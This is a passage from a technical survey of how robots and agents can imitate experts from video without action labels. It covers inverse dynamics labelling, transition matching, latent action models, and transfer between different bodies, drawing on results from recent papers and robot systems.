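DeepMind's agent learned from experts that shared its world. Far more behaviour is available as video, which a learner can replay any number of times. But a video of somebody playing a game or driving a car usually doesn't show which keys or pedals they pressed, so the learner has the transitions from one state to the next and still needs the actions taken at each step.

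Researchers have tried three approaches. The learner can guess the missing actions and copy them. It can practise until its own transitions look like the expert's. Or it can invent codes for whatever caused the transitions and find out later which commands the codes correspond to.

### Guessing the missing actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, describe a method with four steps:

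1. Before it sees any demonstration, the learner acts at random and records each state, action and next state.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model on these records, adjusting the model's parameters θ to maximise Σ log p_θ(a|s,s').
3. It applies the model to each of the expert's transitions and labels the transition with the most probable action.
4. It clones the expert's policy from the labelled recording, as if the labels were real.

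The inverse model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body, such as its joint angles. The same model can therefore label demonstrations of many tasks with actions, and the learner can start copying a new task without further practice.

The labels can be wrong when several actions could have caused a transition. In the river example, a learner that has practised hard paddling and drifting equally often will label every left turn as hard paddling, because hard paddling caused 82% of the left turns in its practice. Suppose it then watches a guide who always drifts. The current takes her left on 20% of her trips, and the learner labels all of those as hard paddling. The policy it clones from these labels will paddle hard on 20% of trips and go left on 34% of all trips.

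Random practice may also never reach the states that matter. For example, a robot that moves its legs at random learns little about running. Torabi and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the learner tries out its cloned policy, retrains the inverse model on the results, relabels the demonstration and repeats. This gives better labels but, unlike the original version, requires practice after the demonstration.

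Other people can supply the recordings used to train an inverse model. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) describes VPT, a 2022 method in which Baker and colleagues trained an inverse model on recordings that included the actions, used it to label web footage with actions, and cloned a policy from the result. Recordings of games and computer screens suit this approach because a key usually does the same thing on everybody's machine, so a model trained on a few people's recorded keystrokes can label everyone else's videos.

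Some keystrokes have no visible effect. When a player presses a key to walk into a wall, she stays where she is, so the video looks the same as if she had pressed nothing.

### Matching the expert's transitions

GAIfO trains a learner without inferring the expert's actions. Its classifier estimates the probability that a pair of successive states came from the expert rather than the learner, and this estimate determines the learner's reward.

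Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues work out the reward for state–action pairs, and the same algebra applies to pairs of states. If the classifier sees equal numbers of pairs from each, its best possible output is c = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_L), where ρ_E and ρ_L are the frequencies of the transition for the expert and the learner. The reward is

log c − log(1 − c) = log(ρ_E/ρ_L).

Suppose the guide goes left on 55% of trips, while the learner always drifts and goes left on 20%. A left turn gives the learner a reward of log(0.55/0.20), or about +1.0, and a right turn gives log(0.45/0.80), or about −0.6. These rewards encourage the learner to paddle hard more often. The classifier has to be updated as the learner's behaviour changes, so training alternates between the two. When the learner also goes left on 55% of trips, both rewards are zero.

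The learner finds by trial and error which of its actions produce the right transitions, and it has to practise again for every new demonstration. Torabi and colleagues object to this repeated practice, and point out that a self-driving car practising on city streets could kill somebody.

### Inventing codes for actions

A learner with only a video and no chance to practise can still notice that some transitions resemble each other. Latent action models use this to learn the codes described earlier. The inverse model, I, turns two successive frames, o_t and o_{t+1}, into a code, z_t, and the forward model, F, predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training adjusts both models to reduce

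L = ‖F(o_t, z_t) − o_{t+1}‖², where z_t = I(o_t, o_{t+1}).

The double bars mean we square the error at each pixel and sum the results. Schmidt and Jiang used this loss in a method called LAPO (latent action policies).

In a simple example, each video frame is a row of five pixels, and one lit pixel moves left or right. In one transition it moves from the second place to the third, so o_t is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and o_{t+1} is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The code can be −1 or +1. The inverse model compares the frames and outputs 0.8, which the method rounds to the nearest code, +1. The forward model receives the first frame and +1 and, partway through training, predicts (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0, 0). The loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the next adjustment moves more of the predicted light to the third place.

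Nothing in the training data specifies that +1 means right, but training still favors giving the two directions different codes. If both moves had the same code and were equally common, the forward model's best prediction would put half the light on each side, for a loss of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 every time. With a different code for each direction, the loss can fall to zero.

### When the code stores the next frame

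If the code can be any list of five numbers, it can store the whole second frame, which is the shortcut described earlier. The loss is then zero, but a move from the second place to the third gets the same code as a move from the fourth place to the third, although the moves are in opposite directions. Two moves to the right get different codes if they end in different places.

Two discrete codes block this shortcut because they can't distinguish five possible next frames. They can still distinguish left from right, which is enough for the forward model to predict the next frame, since it already has the first one. With five codes, the inverse model could again store the position of the light, and with only one, it could not separate the directions.

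Schmidt and Jiang restrict the code with vector quantisation, which replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry in a learned list. In their tests, removing this step made the learner worse. By contrast, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* that quantisation made the codes much less informative about the true actions of simulated robots. Without it, they saw no sign that the inverse model was copying frames. Their robots had continuous actions, such as amounts of force, whereas the games in the earlier study had a few buttons, so a short list may have suited the games better.

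Copying the whole frame is an extreme case, and a code may store only part of the scene. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) measures this leakage by swapping codes between transitions with the same true action and checking how much worse the predictions become. The score is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the code contains only the next frame. LAPO scored between 0.35 and 0.68 on four games, even though its codes are discrete.

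Some leakage may be unavoidable in these games. All four show only the area around the player, so moving brings new ground into view, which the forward model cannot predict unless the code contains information about it.

CLAW keeps continuous codes and discourages leakage directly. Besides making the usual prediction, the forward model has to predict the next frame from the code alone. The inverse model is trained to make this second prediction worse. In the five-pixel video, a code that copied the next frame would make that prediction easy, whereas "+1" would be little help without the first frame, which shows where the light started.

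On the same four games, CLAW's leakage was between 0.17 and 0.51. When Ayalew and colleagues switched off the adversarial training, leakage was even lower on three of the games, but only because the forward model then made little use of the codes, so they held little information that could leak.

In a survival game called Crafter, CLAW's policy gathered wood in 86% of 200 trials, compared with 80.5% for the best rival, 35.5% for LAPO and 25% for random actions. CLAW did much worse with a simulated robot arm, opening a drawer in 13.5% of trials. This was still better than the rivals, which succeeded in 4.5% to 9% of trials, and random movement, which succeeded in 2.5%.

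The forward model can also ignore the code because successive frames are so similar that copying the first one gives a good prediction. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts both models from the same pretrained video generator, which allows further shortcuts. The generator learns to remove noise from images, and a slightly noisy version of the next frame already shows most of what the model must predict. The researchers therefore add heavy noise and make the model predict several future frames together from one clean starting frame, so that it cannot copy each frame from the one before.

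### From codes to commands

Once a learner has codes, it can clone a policy that predicts the expert's next code from the current frame alone. It then needs a decoder to translate codes into commands, and learning the decoder requires some transitions with known actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, discussed earlier, gives conditions under which a small number of these transitions is enough.

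An early version of the idea, ILPO (2019), had no inverse model. Its forward model predicted a next frame for each code in a short list, and training improved only the prediction closest to the actual frame. Schmidt and Jiang explain that a code whose predictions were slightly better early on could get all the training, leaving the rest unused. When they tried ILPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, its policy collapsed in several of them.

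LAPO's inverse model infers the code from what happened. After training on about eight million frames of expert play per game, LAPO needed fewer than 256 labelled transitions to match an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for four million steps. With four million steps of practice as well, LAPO matched the expert, while an agent trained from scratch reached 44% of the expert's score.

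Adding more labels stopped helping beyond a certain point. The decoder's only input was the code, and the same code could stand for different actions in different places. In one game, each true action had four separate clusters of codes.

Two later systems used the same codes for other purposes. Genie (2024) keeps the forward model and turns it into a playable world, where choosing a code produces the next frame. LAPA uses the codes to pretrain a robot policy. According to *From Video to Control* (2026), a model first learns to predict the codes of video transitions from an image and a written instruction. The designers then replace the part that outputs codes with one that outputs real robot actions, and train the model further on a fairly small labelled dataset.

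Cloning codes can go wrong even when the codes are good. Suppose the expert in the five-pixel video moves left half the time and right half the time from the middle. A policy trained to minimise squared error will output 0, the average of −1 and +1, which represents neither move. *LAFP* (Lyu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this policy with one that starts from random noise and shifts it in a few steps towards one of the plausible codes, so different noise can lead to different choices.

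With labels for 10% of the transitions, the method succeeded in an average of 62.6% of episodes across the 16 Procgen games. A cloned policy that used the same labels and the same way of learning codes succeeded in 53.9%. Much of the advantage came from particular games. In Miner, the method succeeded in 87% of episodes and the cloned policy in 32%, but in CaveFlyer the rates were 28% and 19%.

### Motion that has nothing to do with the agent

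In the games and laboratory videos that researchers used first, the agent caused almost all the movement. Ordinary video also contains movement from passers-by, traffic and shaking cameras, which can make a small code a problem rather than a safeguard.

We can extend the five-pixel video with four background pixels that switch on and off together at random. If the code doesn't contain the new background, the forward model's best guess is 0.5 for each of these pixels, giving a total squared error of 4 × 0.5² = 1. If the code doesn't contain the agent's direction, the error is still 0.5. With only two codes available, the models do better by using them for the background, so the code no longer contains the agent's action.

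Nikulin and colleagues tested LAPO on four simulated robots, with 5,000 recorded runs for each. They played videos behind the robots, shook the camera and changed the robots' colours. With these distractions, LAPO did worse than cloning the few runs with action labels and ignoring the rest. It also did worse than the older method of training an inverse model on those labels and using it to label the other runs.

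They then modified LAPO to create LAOM, which compares frames up to ten steps apart, predicts a compressed description of the next frame instead of every pixel, and uses a code of 8,192 numbers instead of 128. The larger code has room for both the background and the action. A simple linear test recovered the true actions from it about eight times more accurately, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than cloning the labelled runs.

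Using the labels earlier helped most. Nikulin and colleagues trained the inverse model so that its codes also predicted the true actions, rather than using the labels only for the decoder. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this raised average performance roughly fourfold, to 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy cloned from the full data with every action labelled. Both methods used the same labels, so the gain came from using them to guide which motion the model encoded while it was still learning.

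Nam and colleagues prefer to summarise all the visible motion first and use the labels later. Their model divides each transition into small patches and describes the change in each patch with an entry from a shared list of local motions. It then combines these descriptions into a code.

One model represented each transition as a list of motions, while another summarised it as a whole. When the models were trained on a two-legged walker and applied unchanged to a running cheetah, error rose by 49% for the first and 65% for the second. In a version that emphasised changes in motion, the increases were 20% and 58%, respectively.

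In the control tests, every method received 32 labelled runs on each robot. The best version of Nam's model earned more reward than its rivals, including LAPO, although some came close. Its codes were slightly harder than LAPO's to predict from the current frame but much easier to translate into real actions. The comparison somewhat favours Nam's model, because the team reported its results with the motion-list size that worked best.

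### Codes that change meaning between scenes

Even without distractions, the same code can mean "forward" in a forest and "turn left" in a street, because the loss compares each prediction only with the next frame of the same clip. If the inverse model swaps +1 and −1 in one scene, and the forward model recognises the scene and swaps them back, the loss does not change.

In *Olaf-World*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) add a reference shared by all scenes. They use a separate video model, already trained and kept fixed, to describe each frame as a list of numbers, and average the change in this description over a short clip. They then train the codes for the clip so that their average points in the same direction as this change. Moving forward changes the description similarly in a forest and on a street, so its codes in the two scenes should become similar too.

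To test this, they trained a simple classifier to recognise eight actions from the codes of first-person game videos, then applied it to third-person videos. It scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for AdaWorld, a method that lacks the shared reference. When the training and test views were swapped, the scores were 0.59 and 0.50. The codes became more consistent across views, but much of the gap remained.

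They also used the codes to train a video generator that responds to commands, then adapted it to the eight labelled actions. The table shows how much the camera movement in the generated first-person videos differed from the movement the commands should have produced.

| Labelled video | Trained on commands only | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| 1 video (about a minute) | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
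| 50 videos (about two hours) | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.023 |

With one minute of labelled video, Olaf-World followed movement commands better than a generator without latent actions did with two hours, and it followed turn commands about equally well. AdaWorld gained most of the same benefit, so learning latent action codes mattered more here than adding the shared reference. All three models could adjust only a small number of weights during adaptation, and Jiang and colleagues expect the advantage of latent actions to shrink if the generator can adjust more.

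### Errors that build up

The usual loss also starts from a real frame at every transition, whereas a robot carrying out a sequence starts each action from wherever the last one left it. If it reaches slightly too far, it grasps from the wrong place and then lifts with a bad grasp.

*ReLAP* (Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues, 2026) trains its forward model on short sequences. The model predicts the result of the first code, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and continues for four steps, which cover 1.6 seconds. It is trained to match the real video at each step. Because each prediction builds on the one before, an error at the fourth step also leads to corrections in the first three codes.

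The team learned the codes from about 11 million short clips of people and robots, then trained a policy on 2,000 labelled demonstrations of 40 table-top tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The policy succeeded in 97.9% of 2,000 test episodes, compared with 65.7% for LAPA. On the ten longest tasks, the figures were 95.2% and 55.4%. Two other recent methods, which impose explicit rules on how codes combine, averaged 98.1% and 98.2%, so the top scores are too close to 100% for this benchmark to reveal much about which approach is best.

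These comparisons also don't show how much the four-step training contributed, because the methods differ in their data and in the pretrained models they build on. In the team's own tests, the forward model depended heavily on the codes but little on their order. Replacing the codes with zeros increased the model's error by 78% on familiar data, while reversing the order of the four codes increased it by only 4%.

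The same policy did less well when the team altered the tasks, averaging 70% success over about 10,000 variations. It succeeded 90% of the time with rearranged objects and 96% with different lighting, but only 21% when the camera moved.

*Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (Kim, Pinto and Kim, 2026) handles long tasks by grouping successive codes into skills of varying length. One policy chooses a skill and another chooses the actions within it. On LIBERO's longest tasks, this system succeeded 67% of the time without video training and 94% after learning from videos of people. However, a simpler policy trained on the individual codes from those videos reached 91%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the codes and not from grouping them.

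### What is left for the labels

Latent action models partly solve recognition. They sort transitions by their effects, and the cloned policy predicts which effect the expert would produce next. They do not recover the expert's goal, and they leave matching, which is finding the learner's own command for each effect, almost entirely to the labelled data. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) confirms that most current systems still clone latent action codes and then use a small labelled set to turn them into physical commands.

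The amount of action-labelled data a learner needs depends on the task. A few hundred labelled transitions were enough for simple games with a handful of buttons. With moving backgrounds, labelling 2.5% of the data recovered less than half of the performance that full labels would have given. ReLAP was tested on the same 40 tasks that its 2,000 labelled demonstrations covered, so its high score does not show that a robot can learn a new task from video alone.

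The action labels also have to come from the body that will act. A player's keystrokes don't show which motors a robot should turn, and the same problem arises whenever a robot learns from recordings of people.

Most of these methods infer slowly, during training, so they learn what the experts in the recordings generally do. A learner that meets a particular expert, such as a woman at the edge of a bog, needs to find out quickly what that expert does.

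Parts of these systems could work at that speed. A trained inverse model can label or encode a new transition as soon as it happens, and both Olaf-World and *One Prior, Two Dynamics* apply the codes from one clip in another scene without retraining. But this reproduces a fixed sequence of effects, which can't adjust to changes in the scene as a policy could. A walker who repeated the woman's steps would step into the mud if a tussock had sunk since she crossed.

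## What if the expert has a different body or viewpoint?

So far, a learner could infer the expert's action by finding which of its own actions would have caused the observed transition. When the expert has a different body, there may be no such action. Suppose a robot watches a woman pick up a mug by hooking two fingers through the handle and resting her thumb on top. The robot's gripper has two stiff fingers that can only move together or apart, so none of its actions will curl a finger. An inverse dynamics model trained on the robot's own movements has no examples of curling fingers either, so its label would be a guess.

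The two bodies also need different descriptions. A robot arm with a gripper often takes seven numbers as a command: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tracked 17 points on people's hands to describe their movements to a robot. They did not try to estimate how far a hand was open, which is hard to judge while it is holding something, so their robots had to learn from recordings of other robot movements when to close the gripper.

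An expert can differ from the learner in at least four ways:

- They may have different viewpoints. The woman looks down on the mug and the robot sees it from across the table, so their observations of the same state differ.
- They may face different dynamics. A heavier arm may respond more slowly to the same command.
- They may have different bodies, so that each has states and actions the other lacks.
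- They may have different objects. The robot's mug may have no handle.

Removing one difference between the expert and the learner can leave others in place. A camera on the woman's forehead shows the robot the mug from her viewpoint, but the robot's hand still differs from hers.

### Two worlds that differ only in their labels

In the simplest case, the learner faces the same problem as the expert under different labels. *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (Zweig and Bruna, 2020) gives the example of a video game on a new, brighter monitor. Every screen looks different, but each bright screen corresponds to exactly one dim screen, and each key does what it did before.

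Let f be a one-to-one map from the learner's states to the expert's. The two decision problems are isomorphic, meaning identical up to relabelling, if

T_L(s'|s,a) = T_E(f(s')|f(s),a)

for all states and actions, and if the starting states match in the same way. T_L and T_E are the dynamics in the learner's world and the expert's. This is a strict form of the correspondence defined earlier, since every state has exactly one partner. Zweig and Bruna assume that both agents use the same commands, so only the states need translating. With different bodies, the learner would need a second map for the actions.

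A learner that knows f can copy any policy. It uses f to translate its current state into the expert's terms, looks up what the expert would do there, and does the same. The difficulty is finding f, which symmetry can make impossible.

Suppose a maze has a central square and four dead ends, each one step from the centre. The learner has a record of the expert's behaviour, written in the expert's own labels for the dead ends, P, Q, R and S. The expert always walks from the centre to P. The learner has also explored the maze with its own sensors and commands, and it labels the dead ends 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it has no data pairing its labels with the expert's.

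There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the letters with the numbers. Because the four dead ends behave identically, all 24 fit the observations perfectly, and exploring the maze for longer would not rule any out. Only six of them pair P with the right number, so a learner that picks a pairing at random will go to the right dead end one time in four.

An irregularity in the maze may help. If P is the only dead end that is two squares long, the learner can identify it from the transitions. If Q is the long one instead, the learner can rule out one number, which raises its chance of finding P to one in three. Without an irregularity, knowing that the two views differ only by a rotation reduces the 24 possible pairings to four, but the chance of finding P is still one in four.

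The learner can solve its problem by watching the expert once through its own sensors. If the expert walks to dead end 3, then P is 3. Six pairings remain because the learner still can't tell Q, R and S apart, but it would go to dead end 3 under all six.

### What watching the expert is worth

Zweig and Bruna prove a general result of this kind for a learner that already knows the expert's policy and dynamics in the expert's labels. In their offline setting, the learner watches the expert's policy at work in the learner's own world, without seeing the actions or acting itself. In their online setting, the learner acts in its own world but never sees the expert there. (They use the words differently from the rest of this account, where "online" means during the encounter.)

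In the offline setting, the learner first calculates a table of how often each state should follow each other state under the expert's policy. It then builds a second table by counting these transitions in its own world. The two tables are roughly the same, except that the rows and columns are shuffled. From each table, the algorithm computes a list of numbers for every state that doesn't change when the states are shuffled. It recovers f by pairing the states whose lists are most similar.

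This works only if the expert's pattern of movement is clearly asymmetric, since otherwise two states could have the same fingerprint. But the algorithm ignores states that the expert visits with a frequency below some threshold, t, so identical dead ends that the expert never enters do no harm. With enough observations, the mismatch between the learner's behaviour and the expert's is very probably at most

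2t|S| / (1 − γ)²,

where |S| is the number of states. The number of observations needed depends heavily on how rare and how nearly symmetric the remaining states are, but grows only with the logarithm of |S|.

The bound is loose. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, keeping it to 0.1 requires a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the learner must watch long enough to measure states that are almost that rare. So the theorem shows that transfer is possible in principle, but not in one short encounter.

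Zweig and Bruna use a nearly symmetric example to prove a lower bound for the online setting. The agent chooses between two rooms, and chance then decides which of two exits it leaves by. The first exit has a probability of ½ + ε in the room the expert always chooses and ½ − ε in the other. A learner that saw the expert enter a room would immediately know which one the expert chooses, but a learner that never sees the expert can tell the rooms apart only by going through them repeatedly and counting exits. This takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, or about 10,000 if ε is 0.01 and we ignore constants.

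The choice of room matters little for a learner that seeks only reward at one of the exits, because the two rooms are almost equally good. But the imitator has to choose the same room as the expert, so a tiny difference in the dynamics matters a great deal.

### Learning a translation

The theory assumes an exact one-to-one map, which Zweig and Bruna accept is too strict in general. A hand and a gripper have no such map, so practical methods search for an approximate one.

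Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, train networks to translate one robot's states and actions into another's. If Φ translates states and H translates actions, the aim is that

Φ(T₁(s,a)) = T₂(Φ(s), H(s,a)).

This is Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's condition for a correspondence, written with functions instead of lists of pairs. Training reduces the difference between the two sides.

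The most accurate translations come from paired trajectories, in which somebody has matched the two robots' movements step by step. This matching takes expertise and a lot of work. Unpaired trajectories are much easier to collect, and dynamics cycle-consistency learns translations from them by enforcing the equation above. It also requires that translated actions translate back into the originals, and that translations resemble states and actions the other robot produces.

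None of these checks rules out a consistent mistake. Suppose each robot has two recordings, A and B, and the correct translation pairs A with A and B with B. Wang and colleagues point out that a translation that swaps them can also satisfy the equation perfectly, even though the learner has then confused two dead ends of the maze.

They address this with weakly paired data, in which people compare only one simple feature of the two robots. People struggle to say which posture of a five-legged robot matches a given posture of a four-legged one, but they can easily tell whether both are in the same place on the floor. These judgements are used to train a similarity score that constrains the translation. They also check the translation over several steps at a time, because small errors accumulate. In a test with two-legged and three-legged runners, checking further ahead improved performance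 up to about five steps. The combined method did much better than earlier ones in simulation and on a real robot.

As in the maze, the extra information doesn't need to resolve every ambiguity. Knowing where both robots are does not determine which leg of one corresponds to which leg of the other, but this may not matter if the task is to reach a particular spot.

### Copying where the hand goes

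Designers can also choose the correspondence themselves. Retargeting converts one body's motion into another's by keeping some chosen feature the same, usually the position of the hand.

Suppose a woman's upper arm and forearm are each 30 cm long, while a robot's are 40 cm and 20 cm. When she reaches for a mug with her elbow at a right angle, her wrist is 42.4 cm from her shoulder. If the robot copied the right angle, its wrist would be 44.7 cm from its shoulder, overshooting by more than 2 cm. To put its wrist in the right place, it has to bend its elbow to about 83 degrees. Working out joint angles from a desired hand position is called inverse kinematics. Sometimes there is no solution, because this robot can't bring its wrist within 20 cm of its shoulder, even with its elbow folded shut.

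*Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of learning from first-person video, describes EgoVLA, a system that learns from human video to predict wrist position and hand shape. Retargeting then converts these predictions into robot movements, and the designers fine-tune the model on a few robot demonstrations.

Kareer and colleagues, most of whom work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, do some of the alignment between people and robots by hand, although they say they use no explicit alignment. They define a person's equivalent of a gripper from the palm, middle finger and ring finger, and describe its movement in the same form as a robot's. Their model, like EgoVLA, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

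The team first trained this model on a large and varied collection of robot data, then fine-tuned it on equal parts of human video and robot data from similar tasks. Each test included something that only the human video had shown, such as an unfamiliar home or a rule for sorting eggs by colour.

| Test | Human video | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
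| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

In the egg test, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, so it mainly had to learn from the video which carton to use. But the videos also affected how the robot moved. In the tidying tests, one part of the model chose the next step and another carried it out. When only the first part had learned from people, the second misinterpreted some instructions. For example, when told to pick up a spice bottle, it might take one that was already on the tray.

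The benefit depended on earlier training with robots. A model with no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the variety of tasks and scenes, gained nothing from the human video. The gain was clear with three-quarters of the variety, and larger when the pretraining included other kinds of robot. As variety increased, the model's internal representations of human and robot data overlapped more. This may explain the transfer, although the experiment shows only that overlap and transfer increased together.

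Kareer and colleagues also tested transfer between robots. They collected 400 demonstrations (about seven and a half hours) of the table-clearing task on one type of arm and tested the model on another. The demonstrations helped, as human video did, but neither was as useful as data from the target arm. On the egg and dresser tasks, though, human video was nearly as useful as a comparable amount of data from the target robot.

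Human video can also fill gaps in a small robot dataset. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 34 robot demonstrations of sweeping cubes, in which the gripper covered only a small part of the workspace. The model succeeded once in ten attempts. Adding 419 human recordings, which covered nearly five times the area, raised this to four in ten. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck, but the wider coverage is a plausible explanation.

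### Matching objects instead of limbs

If the task is to put a mug on a shelf, the learner can emulate the expert by looking at where the mug went and which part of it the expert held. It may not need to know how the expert's fingers moved.

*MatchingPolicy* (She, Yu and colleagues, 2026) matches the objects in one or two demonstrations with those in a new scene. A vision model, already trained on other images, represents each point on an object as a list of numbers. To match a point on the handle of a mug in the demonstration, the system looks for the point on the new mug with the most similar list. A separate policy uses the matched points to predict how the gripper should move. The team trained this policy on more than 150,000 simulated trajectories in which the true matches were known.

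The system handles new objects and, because it compares views from three cameras, some changes of viewpoint. The demonstrator and the learner both have grippers, so the method doesn't address differences in body.

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to human demonstrators. It records people with camera glasses and converts the video into a representation centred on the interaction, which a policy can use whether a person or a robot is acting. With no robot data, robots succeeded in an average of 92.5% of attempts at four real tasks after training on 30 minutes of video per task, and 75% after training on 15 minutes. The policy also did 41 percentage points better than one trained on robot demonstrations that took the same time to collect.

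EgoZero, which the survey of first-person video describes, uses no robot data and represents the scene in a way that doesn't depend on the body doing the task. It reached a 70% success rate across seven tasks, with 20 minutes of recording for each.

These results show that, with the right representation, a robot can learn a task without any examples of robots doing it. Without robot data, the system can't learn how a hand corresponds to a gripper, so its designers have to supply that information. Such methods should work best when the way an object moves matters more than how the hand moves it. A two-fingered gripper may be unable to roll a pencil the way a person's fingers do, however well the robot tracks the pencil.

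### Shared codes and shared predictions

A learner can use the latent action models from the previous section to learn part of the correspondence. If a model assigns the same code to lifting a cup whether a hand or a gripper does it, the learner can get the code from human video and learn from robot data which command corresponds to it.

In *GeoLAM*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) learned codes from 19,860 hours of human video, without robot video or hand tracking. To limit how much the codes stored about lighting and camera movement, the team also trained them to predict how surfaces in the scene moved and turned in three dimensions, using another model's estimates as targets.

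To see what the codes contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise actions from them. It was right 74% of the time on human videos and 68% on robot videos, so codes learned only from people also captured much of what robots did. With codes from LAPA (see the previous section), accuracy was 15% on human videos and 24% on robot videos.

The team then trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a bowl on a plate. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts in familiar scenes and 18 of 20 with a new bowl or background. A similar model without the codes also succeeded 19 times in familiar scenes, but only 13 times in the changed ones. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would still occur about one time in eight. Because the robot also had demonstrations of the task it was performing, the experiment tests how well human video makes a skill robust,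 not whether the robot can learn a new skill from people.

GR00T 2, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, learns to predict both the robot's next movements and what the cameras will show afterwards. Human video can help train the second prediction even without robot commands. According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, NVIDIA trained the model on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video. NVIDIA reports that the model's predecessor used 20,854 hours. In a controlled comparison on 72 real tasks, increasing the amount of human video raised the average progress score from 50% to 70%.

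The same article reports two tests of transfer between bodies, in which neither robot had seen its own body perform the task. In the first, a robot learned from human demonstrations to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and it succeeded 65% of the time. In the second, a robot arm learned to assemble a toy truck from demonstrations people gave with a hand-held gripper, and it succeeded 60% of the time.

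Both still needed general data on how their own bodies move. GR00T 2's training also included 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% with five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* still calls transfer between robots with very different bodies an open challenge.

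### One video, then action

All of these methods adjust a network's weights to learn a new task from people. A faster learner would keep its weights fixed and act on a single video given as input, just as DeepMind's agent receives its observations of the expert as input.

In *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation*, Dasari and Gupta (2020) trained a network to control a simulated robot using a video of a different-looking simulated robot putting an object in a bin. The network also received the current view of the robot it controlled. It could weight parts of the video differently, which let it attend to the relevant object and ignore irrelevant ones, such as a table leg. It also had to predict the action between two successive views, which encouraged it to represent the dynamics.

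The second robot completed 88.8% of its attempts across 16 combinations of object and bin, compared with 23.8% when the network used an LSTM instead. However, these tests used familiar kinds of task, with new starting positions for the objects. Both robots also took the same kind of command, a target position for the gripper, which ordinary control software converted into joint movements. The designers had therefore dealt with much of the difference between the bodies before training began.

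Tasks have since become much longer. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from August 2026, describes a model that watches one video of a person doing a task and then attempts it. The tasks, such as potting a plant or cooking a pancake, last up to ten minutes and were not in the training data. In the potting test, the robot started work 11 minutes after the company began recording the demonstration. During training, the video that specified a task could come from a different scene, viewpoint or body, so the model had to learn which parts of a demonstration carry over.

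Skild AI compared this model with one that received written instructions, using the same data and essentially the same network. After training on 100,000 hours of data, the model that watched a video succeeded at 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, and the one with written instructions succeeded at 9%. The second model needed about 380 robot demonstrations of a new task to match the first. With 2,000 it reached 86%, so one video is not yet as good as a large number of robot demonstrations.

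The 66% is the success rate for single steps, and a person corrected each failure so that the test could continue. If steps failed independently, a robot with this success rate would complete ten in a row without help less than 2% of the time. S1 may do better because it often tries again after a mistake, but the score doesn't measure how often it finishes a whole task alone.

The model can adapt a demonstration to the robot's situation. When a demonstrator used a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, the robot used the cup. Large shifts in the objects' positions, and even substitute objects, did little to hurt the model's performance. It did significantly worse when the new layout required half the actions to switch to the other arm, so it seems to use more from the video than the final goal.

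A ten-minute video also requires the policy to use a long history. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, says NVIDIA's RoboTTT extends the history a robot policy can use about a thousandfold. Skild AI argues that RoboTTT and other rivals have so far handled only short or familiar tasks.

### Who supplies the correspondence?

The table shows how much robot data each result required, but its success rates can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks are too different.

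| System | Human data | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEgo | 30 minutes per task | None | 92.5% over four tasks |
| EgoZero | 20 minutes per task | None | 70% over seven tasks |
| Physical Intelligence's model | 3 to 5 hours per task | Similar tasks, after large-scale robot pretraining | 50% to 78% over four tests |
| ACE-Ego-0 | 419 recordings of the task | 34 demonstrations of the task, after pretraining | 4 successes in 10 |
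| GeoLAM | 19,860 hours of general video | 100 demonstrations of the task | 95% in familiar scenes, 90% in changed ones |
| GR00T 2, funnel task | 403,000 hours of general video, plus demonstrations of the task | 23,500 hours of general data, none of this task | 65% |
| S1 | One video per task | A share of 100,000 hours of mixed data | 66% of steps |

The systems with no robot data rely most on a correspondence that people designed. Retargeting is the clearest case, but any system that describes a hand's movement as if the hand were a gripper also relies on one. This works well for picking things up and putting them down, because the position of the hand is most of what matters, but a designer has to work out a new correspondence for a body that has no obvious hand.

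Translation maps and latent actions learn more of the correspondence from data, but they still need something that links the two bodies, such as weakly paired states or a hundred robot demonstrations. GR00T 2 and Physical Intelligence's model need little or no robot data for a new task because their earlier training covered many tasks and bodies and included robot data.

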